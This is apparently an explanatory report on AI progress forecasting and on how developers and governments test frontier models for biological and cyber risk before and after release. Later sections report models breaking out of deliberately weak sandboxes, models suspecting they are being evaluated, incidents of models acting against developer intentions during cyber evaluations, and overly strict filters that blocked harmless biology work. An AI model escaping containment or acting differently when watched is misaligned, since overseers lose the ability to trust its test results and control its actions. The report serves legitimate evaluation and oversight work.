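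In a 2021 discussion of Christiano's argument, Yudkowsky said that smooth progress in technology need not produce smooth effects. He gave the example of protein prediction, where the first AlphaFold clearly foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing laboratory methods. He thought DeepMind had succeeded by combining many pieces that others might have found separately. He added that neither program had yet changed the wider world much, because designing a vaccine was already quick and approving it was slow.

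### What the cases say about each view

Yudkowsky is right that a few design changes can improve a system a great deal. Two changes to AlphaGo Zero's network added more than 600 Elo points each. But the four TPUs he cites are only the hardware it used to play. Training required more than a thousand searches at once, so the simple design still depended on a large amount of computation.

His point about discarding human knowledge has not applied well to other systems. AlphaFold 2 needed a public archive that laboratories had spent decades filling, and GPT and Claude learned from what people have written. To design protein binders, Claude used specialists' programs and a 16,000-word prompt full of expert advice. This looks much like the world of shared components that Hanson described.

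General-purpose models also count against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would come from complicated combinations of tools, since a single network can now write programs, learn an unfamiliar game and propose protein sequences. Yudkowsky has since said that reality turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was, because such general systems needed so little complexity in their design. That is a fair point about design, although the same models still do better with good tools and a good harness.

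Hanson's doubt that one team could get far ahead has held up better. Other researchers built KataGo with methods like AlphaZero's, and David Baker's group reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's within a year. On ARC-AGI-3, the top official score passed from Anthropic to OpenAI, back to Anthropic and then to OpenAI again between June and September 2026. But none of these leads came from an AI that was rapidly improving itself, so the cases in the tables do not test the situation in which Yudkowsky most expects one project to get far ahead of its rivals.

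Christiano's rule fits the games well. Many people worked on chess for decades, and progress was steady. Small teams wrote Go programs until DeepMind started working on the game, and progress then jumped above its earlier trend.

Protein prediction is harder to fit to this rule. It had been a famous problem for half a century, and the CASP organisers think DeepMind's rivals together had more people and computers than DeepMind. AlphaFold 2 was still perhaps six to eight years early. Christiano's defenders could say that the rivals' effort shouldn't count in full because it was split among competing groups. That is plausible, but it makes the rule less useful for forecasting, because unless people agree in advance on how to measure effort, they can explain any jump afterwards by saying that the effort was too small or too scattered.

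ARC-AGI-3 looks like an even clearer exception. Companies were already spending enormous sums on general-purpose models when the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. But the benchmark was new, so the trend in this skill before March is unknown. Developers may also have started working on such games only after the release, and a steady improvement in the underlying skill could have produced the jump.

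Suppose a model has to draw ten correct conclusions in a row to win a game. If it gets each one right 60% of the time, it will win 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, of its games. If its accuracy rises to 95%, it will win about 60%. Real games are more complicated, and the official score also counts actions, but the example shows how a modest gain in reliability can look like a leap from failure to success.

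Yudkowsky argued something close to this explanation about AlphaFold, so it does not settle the dispute in Christiano's favour. Many tasks outside games need a long series of correct steps. Someone who sees only whether the whole task succeeds will get little warning before it does, even if performance on every step has been improving smoothly for years. Christiano would answer that a model that is right 80% of the time at each step already has commercial uses, since a person can correct its mistakes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how useful systems are just before they become reliable.

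### How rare large jumps are

A forecaster could ignore these arguments and ask how often technologies jump. AI Impacts' survey of 37 trends found ten robust jumps equivalent to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and five of between ten and a hundred years. It also found 48 other departures of at least ten years, but from trends too unclear to make the jump remarkable.

Ten large jumps in 37 trends is a low rate per year, because many of the trends cover a very long time. If they averaged only 100 years, there would be one large jump per 370 years of trend history. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower still, because Grace's team was looking for jumps when it chose what to study. AI Impacts therefore considers a large jump in any particular technology very unlikely unless there is a special reason to expect one.

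Past jumps suggest what such a reason might be. Nuclear weapons depended on newly discovered physics, a sudden, massive investment, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material. YBCO, a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures, followed a surprising discovery a year earlier. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 times higher than the previous record, perhaps mainly because no one had wanted such an inaccurate gun before. AlphaGo resembles the cases where someone suddenly decided to spend much more, while ARC-AGI-3 resembles those with a threshold.

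Some threshold jumps are predictable. In 1957 the first intercontinental missile cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile has to travel extremely fast to cover that distance at all, so the first one was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this. The equivalent in AI would be to measure how reliably models perform single steps and use that to estimate when they should start to complete whole tasks.

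AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the usual arguments for expecting a jump near AGI and finds none convincing, though it calls the question open. One argument is that intelligence might depend on a single simple method. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps are still rare. Another argument is that AlphaZero was a jump in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts had not investigated this claim, but asked whether anyone had previously put much effort into that ability.

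AI Impacts would think jumps near AGI more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already worked hard to improve. AlphaFold 2 comes closest. People had worked hard on protein-structure prediction, and its jump of six to eight years' progress was not far short of the ten that would count as substantial. Someone who found the AI Impacts argument persuasive should therefore put the chance of a jump near AGI above the historical rate, but only somewhat, because AlphaFold 2 is one near miss in a specialised field, chosen for attention because it was so impressive.

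### Trends and the difficulty of tasks

Forecasting from a historical rate or a trend line means assuming that the future will resemble the past. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for Epoch AI, argues that this works for tasks AI can already do at least slightly, but fails for tasks it can't yet do at all. For those, he would reason from the task's difficulty, using the brain's computing power, the available training data and the resources needed to check answers.

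Erdil's main evidence is that people have generalised badly from the AI of their day. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well only at tasks whose rules programmers could write down. Shortly afterwards, neural networks learned many tasks without such rules. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, omitted programming, mathematics and image generation. Erdil also mentions Hanson, who had asked experts how far AI had come in 20 years and extrapolated that human-level AI would take a century or more.

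Erdil then gives an example of how one might reason from difficulty. He estimates that the brain does about 10^15 calculations a second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so learning over that time takes about 10^24 calculations. Developers have already used that much computation to train a single model, so he infers that what's missing is a better learning algorithm.

To estimate when someone will find it, he takes evolution as an upper limit, at 10^45 calculations. He guesses that AI research has used between 10^26 and 10^30 so far and will use a thousand times more by 2030. If each power of ten is equally likely to be the one that brings success, and research starts from 10^30, the chance of success is

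3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. An upper limit of 10^36 would raise the 20% to 50%, and nobody knows how much of evolution's search was necessary. The method is more useful for ruling out extreme confidence than for choosing a year.

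Erdil's argument is more useful for predicting the order in which AI will master tasks. He expects AI to do best where it has much more data than people do and where evolution has not already given people an efficient method. Chess and Go meet both conditions, since programs can play millions of practice games and evolution did not select people for skill at either game. The argument also fits AI's success with protein structures and its failure with RNA, for which laboratories have measured far fewer structures. For the same reasons, he expects AI to master scientific reasoning before physical skills such as moving around and handling objects.

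Erdil's rule for when to use each method is less reliable. Go programs already played at a strong amateur level in 2014, so by his rule extrapolating the trend should have worked, but DeepMind's arrival made the earlier trend a poor guide. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score was 0.5% in March 2026, so there was no trend to extend and a forecaster would have had to reason from the difficulty of the games. People learn them quickly from very little experience, which by Erdil's reasoning should have made them hard for AI, so a forecaster using it would have had no reason to expect what happened in September.

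## How milestone results inform evaluation before and after release

Nobody can reliably predict what the next model will be able to do, so developers and governments have to test each one. They can't test everything, and milestone results help them choose what to test. A result suggests that a system may have some ability, and a targeted test checks whether it has that ability in a form that could cause harm. If the ability passes a capability threshold, the level at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards, the developer adds them or delays the release. After release, monitoring and repeat tests check whether the original assessment still holds.

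### From a result to a test

OpenAI reported that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to five targets. A biosecurity tester would want to know whether the model could help someone make a dangerous protein, but this result can't show that. A protein that binds its target isn't necessarily harmful, specialised models did part of the work, and experts ran the experiment. The tester needs controlled tests on tasks much closer to the feared misuse, preferably with a comparison group of people who work without the model.

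Testers usually try to find the most a model can do. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested the model with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The version closest to the one OpenAI launched scored higher on three of four knowledge benchmarks than any model SecureBio had tested before. It could also carry out protein-design projects. According to its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It tests everyday safety, such as how the model handles forbidden content, at the lowest effort because most people use the model that way.

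Refusals can lower a model's test score and so hide an ability. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on what it answers. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3% (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo*, 2026). Because the models share the same weights, the 15-point gap doesn't measure a difference in knowledge.

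OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. Rosalind scored 85% by this method, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability. The method is deliberately generous, since the model would probably have got some of the questions it refused wrong.

Small differences in test conditions also matter when a score is near a threshold. On the same day, OpenAI lowered Astra's score on an outside biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web during the test and the models it was compared with had not.

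### How developers reviewed AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2

DeepMind published an account of its safety review when it launched AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security throughout AlphaFold's development. An internal team and outside experts listed the possible risks and benefits and assessed how likely each was, and a company safety council reviewed the assessment. At first, scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a free server, where DeepMind also planned a narrow trial of screening users' requests.

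The review concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other readily available structure-prediction tools. Griffin and colleagues also note that the model is neither a language model nor a tool for designing new proteins. They give reasons for the conclusion, but no test score or threshold that an outsider could check.

Comparing a new tool with existing ones is reasonable, because withholding it does little good if people can already get something equivalent. But the comparison can miss a gradual rise in risk. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5%, each increase could be judged immaterial, but together they would raise it by 63%. Reviewing one tool alone can also miss what it contributes to others. AlphaFold 3 does not design proteins, but Claude used structure-prediction programs to rank its own protein designs.

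Critics suspected that the limits on AlphaFold 3 had little to do with safety. An opinion piece in Undark contrasts AlphaFold 3 with AlphaMissense, an earlier DeepMind model that predicts the effects of mutations. DeepMind published the code for AlphaMissense but withheld parts of the model, explicitly to prevent unsafe uses. The piece argues that if DeepMind had the same worry about AlphaFold 3, it should have said so. DeepMind had concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release, so commercial interests probably explain much of the restriction.

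Developers of two other biological models limited the models' training data. EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, announced the protein model ESM3 in June 2024. It openly released only a small version, which has 1.4 billion parameters to the largest version's 98 billion, and offered the larger ones through its own servers. Before training the open version, it removed sequences of viruses and of agents officially listed as dangerous.

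The Arc Institute in California and its partners took a similar approach with Evo 2, a model of DNA that they released in February 2025. They left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. They published the weights, the code and the training data, along with tests in which the model did poorly on the excluded viruses. These tests are stronger public evidence than a statement that experts were satisfied, because other researchers can repeat them.

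Withholding data has a drawback, since the same viral sequences are useful for developing vaccines. Open release also makes the first review more important, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards when someone finds a problem.

All of these reviews were voluntary. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article calling for governance of biological models, describes a pledge by developers around the world to work out how to test their models for dangerous abilities and to run such tests before release. It calls this a crucial first step. But a pledge binds only the people who sign it, and they are probably already more careful than average.

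### Compute thresholds in law

Officials need a way to tell which models a law covers before anyone has tested them, so several governments have set thresholds for the amount of compute used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the US government for any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order did not forbid developers to release models above these thresholds.

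For most large models, one can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA, so its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 calculations. That is 22 times the order's threshold for biological models and about 1/45 of the order's general threshold. The lower threshold therefore covered models that the general one would have missed.

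AlphaFold 2, the most useful milestone result in biology, would have fallen below both compute thresholds. Even if its chips had run at top speed throughout, training would have taken less than 10^22 calculations, under a tenth of the threshold written specifically for biology. Compute is a practical way to decide which developers should answer questions, but a poor measure of what a model can do.

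President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which also ended its lower threshold for biological models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and it requires developers of such models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 sets its threshold at 10^26 calculations. Neither law has a lower threshold for biological models, and a specialised protein model can fall outside the European rule because it is not general-purpose.

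Compute thresholds also go out of date, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less training compute. And they don't count computation after training, although Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the harness can change a model's performance without further training.

### Capability thresholds and precaution

Developers' own policies use thresholds of ability instead of compute, so developers have to make decisions on unclear evidence. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The company's policy defined "High" capability in biology as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this level, but treated it as High and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

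This kind of precaution makes sense if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the model has the ability, L is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is the cost of the safeguards. If L is 50 times C, safeguards are worth having whenever p is above 2%. A developer can therefore be fairly confident that a model lacks a dangerous ability and still be right to act as though it has it. The weak point is L, which nobody can estimate well for an event as rare as a biological attack.

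Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, says the model had reached CB-1, which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It had not reached CB-2, which would mean it could replace the rare expertise that limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic made this judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had introduced with Fable 5.

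The next version, in November, led to the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedicine have to apply for Mythos. Similarly, OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 High in biology and gives it only to approved organisations, whose qualified staff must review its results before acting on them in an experiment. Crossing a threshold has often changed who may use a model and for what, but has not prevented its release.

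Google DeepMind's policy uses "critical capability levels". In The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, says that if the company were reaching such a level without adequate safeguards, "we would not be launching". She said in July 2026 that it had not reached that point.

The main weakness of these policies is that the developer decides whether its own model has reached a threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the November model had not reached CB-2 but asks what result would have changed the company's mind. He says each model scores a little higher than the last, and Anthropic decides whether that is enough. He also disputes Anthropic's judgement on a separate threshold, for speeding up AI research, citing an estimate by the testing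 organisation METR that AI was accelerating such research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times. The estimate was for a different, internal model, though he considers the two models reasonably close.

Anthropic has also updated its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and so leaves out other ways it might help.

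A number fixed in advance would let outsiders check the decision, and OpenAI's 80% marker is a step toward that. But the number can be wrong, because the test may turn out to be too easy or its questions may have been in the models' training data, a problem CASP avoids by using unpublished protein structures. A developer could publish the number and the reasons for it before testing begins, and explain any later departure from it. Readers could then tell whether the developer departed from the number because the test was bad or because the result was inconvenient.

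### What happened when novices tried the work

Most biological tests of language models and most tests of protein models are run on computers. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value", because it is unclear whether better scores make the models more useful in the real world. The same doubt applies to tests of whether a model is dangerous, since a model may answer an expert's questions about laboratory work very well and still be little help to a beginner doing that work.

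Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. Each participant worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus that is common in gene therapy and not known to cause disease.

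The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial around one guess at the success rates. Biologists and skilled forecasters gave another in a survey.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Survey forecast, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result, core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
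| Result, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Both forecasts were far too high for both groups and also wrong about the benefit of the models. By contrast, the same generation of models had outscored experts on some benchmarks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. The models often gave wrong answers when a task required choosing the right pieces of DNA, and a novice had little chance of noticing.

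However, the trial had too few successes to show that the models were useless. One more success in the language-model group would have made the two rates almost equal. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with anything from a large disadvantage to more than double the success rate. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with this many completions would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

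The group with models did slightly better on other measures in the trial. It did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of its members reached the step. This is much weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because someone who never starts a task misses all of its steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

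The trial's conditions could make the danger seem greater or smaller than it is. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so a real project would be harder in those respects. But they were beginners at using AI, with four hours of training, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

The trial's biggest limitation is its age. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to them two weeks before the trial ended in August 2025. The result is good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but it can't establish that a late-2026 model is safe. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

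Newer evidence comes mostly from experts. In trials that thezvi quotes from the Mythos 5.2 system card, small expert teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult research assignment with the model. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without it, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important. The time savings are also only estimates, because no team worked without the model for comparison. Hong's trial gives a reason for caution about such estimates. Over the weeks, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people who had the models became less convinced that they did.

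### Three successes in ten attempts

Cybersecurity is easier to test realistically than biology because the work happens on computers. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports on a British government test from April 2026. The institute built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

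The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos completed the task in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later Mythos was twice as good as the first.

If a model's true success rate is p, the probability of exactly k successes in 10 independent attempts is

P(k) = [10! / (k! × (10 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

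The 95% interval for a model with 3 successes covers the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with that result. It runs from about 7%, where the chance of 3 or more successes is 2.5%, to about 65%, where the chance of 3 or fewer is 2.5%. The same calculation works for the other models.

| Model | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
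| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos overlap heavily, and the difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts could easily be luck. Dividing the nine successes at random between two sets of ten attempts would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time.

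The "first to finish" result is much firmer because it does not depend on the exact success rate. A model can't complete 32 linked steps by chance, so even one complete attack shows that it has the ability, unless it found a shortcut that the designers had missed. The result is less firm about the models that failed. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been able to finish occasionally. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos and 16 for Opus 4.6, is more informative here because it uses every attempt.

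None of these figures measures the chance of success against a real company. The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended one. This evidence is enough to justify safeguards. OpenAI later placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, its highest cybersecurity threshold, partly because the model could find unknown flaws in software.

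### Why testing continues after release

A pre-release test measures one version of a model with one set of tools and one budget, all of which can change. For example, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulated network that the first version had failed to finish. The AI Security Institute concludes that a new version of an existing model can change the Institute's estimate of what AI can do, even when no company has launched anything new.

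Users may also run a model with more computing power than the testers did. To compare models over time, the institute limits each one to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit, and also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. On the simulated networks, models were still improving at 100 million tokens. A rating measured under a small token limit can therefore become too low even if the model stays the same, because computing gets cheaper or someone writes better software around the model.

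How often to retest depends partly on how fast models improve. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the two newest models then exceeded that trend. At the February rate, the length grows about 2.4 times in six months and nearly sixfold in a year, so yearly testing would miss a large increase between tests. The tests also need replacing. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, and the institute is now building simulations with active defences because the old ones no longer show differences between the best models.

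Weaknesses in safeguards can also go unnoticed during daily use, as KataGo's blind spot did for years. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover 133 million exchanges with its contractors over 11 months. No test of the model could have revealed this, because the fault was in the system around it.

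Some models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put a model in a deliberately weak sandbox, an isolated environment it was not supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used something from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. The improvement may be real, or it may be partly because the model recognised the test. Anthropic accepts that such suspicion makes behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Three outside organisations tested the underlying model before release, but they face the same difficulty.

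Monitoring real use avoids that problem but finds trouble only after it has started. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude write a short safety assessment, hidden from users, after its replies in a large share of conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 these assessments catch 94% of high-priority harmful conversations, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic measured the 94% against a slower, more thorough classifier, so the figure leaves out harmful conversations that both systems missed.

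When real cases are rare, even a 1% error rate can make most flags false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are seriously harmful, and the system flags 94 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. This is a good reason to use the flags only to choose conversations for further review, as Anthropic does, and not to block users automatically.

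Monitoring has changed one of Anthropic's judgements. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic could not establish that any of the scientists intended harm, but it banned their accounts and used the findings to improve its safeguards. Its 2025 tests had shown that its models then could not give real help with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Anthropic says this is no longer true of its newer models, and it has extended its restrictions to more kinds of biology.

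A retest can also lead a company to loosen its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Fable 5 still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* uses captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic parts of snake venom, to show why harmless work is hard to separate from dangerous work. A looser filter needs its own test because the earlier evidence of safety was for the stricter one.

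A developer therefore has reason to test again whenever it updates the model, adds tools, changes the safeguards or gives access to new groups of people. Signs of misuse, a sudden jump on an outside benchmark and the passage of time are also reasons to retest. Only the benchmark jump is a milestone in the usual sense.

### Do milestones point testers to the wrong places?

Milestone results come from tasks that are easy to score, so using them to plan safety tests may lead testers to measure the wrong abilities. Easily scored tests are also faster to run, which makes this problem worse. A company can run a new model through a set of biology questions in a day. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and 153 people to learn how much models help in a laboratory, and they published the results six months later, when newer models were already in use. Testers under pressure to finish before a launch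 will naturally choose a set of questions over a laboratory study.

Events in 2026 support the objection. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by a model acting against its developers' intentions. The estimate went from "very low" to "low" because a series of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain how its models behave. The gap in the bioweapon filters was unrelated to ability. Someone who followed only benchmark records would have had no warning of either.

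Milestone results are still useful because they are public, take little effort to collect, and sometimes reveal a change that no one was looking for. Easy tests can also lead to better ones. The AI Security Institute began with simple questions in a chat window, moved on to separate hacking exercises, and then built its simulated networks because real attacks require many steps in a row.

How much a milestone changes risk depends on the steps that nobody has measured. Suppose a harmful project has five independent steps, and a person has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a new model raises the chance on one step to 95%, the total rises only to 6%. But if the person already had a 95% chance on each of the other four steps and a 5% chance on the remaining one, the same model would raise the total from 4% to 77%. The model's benchmark results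 would be the same in both cases. Testers can distinguish the cases only by measuring the other four steps, and in biology those are mostly the slow, practical ones that Hong's participants struggled with.
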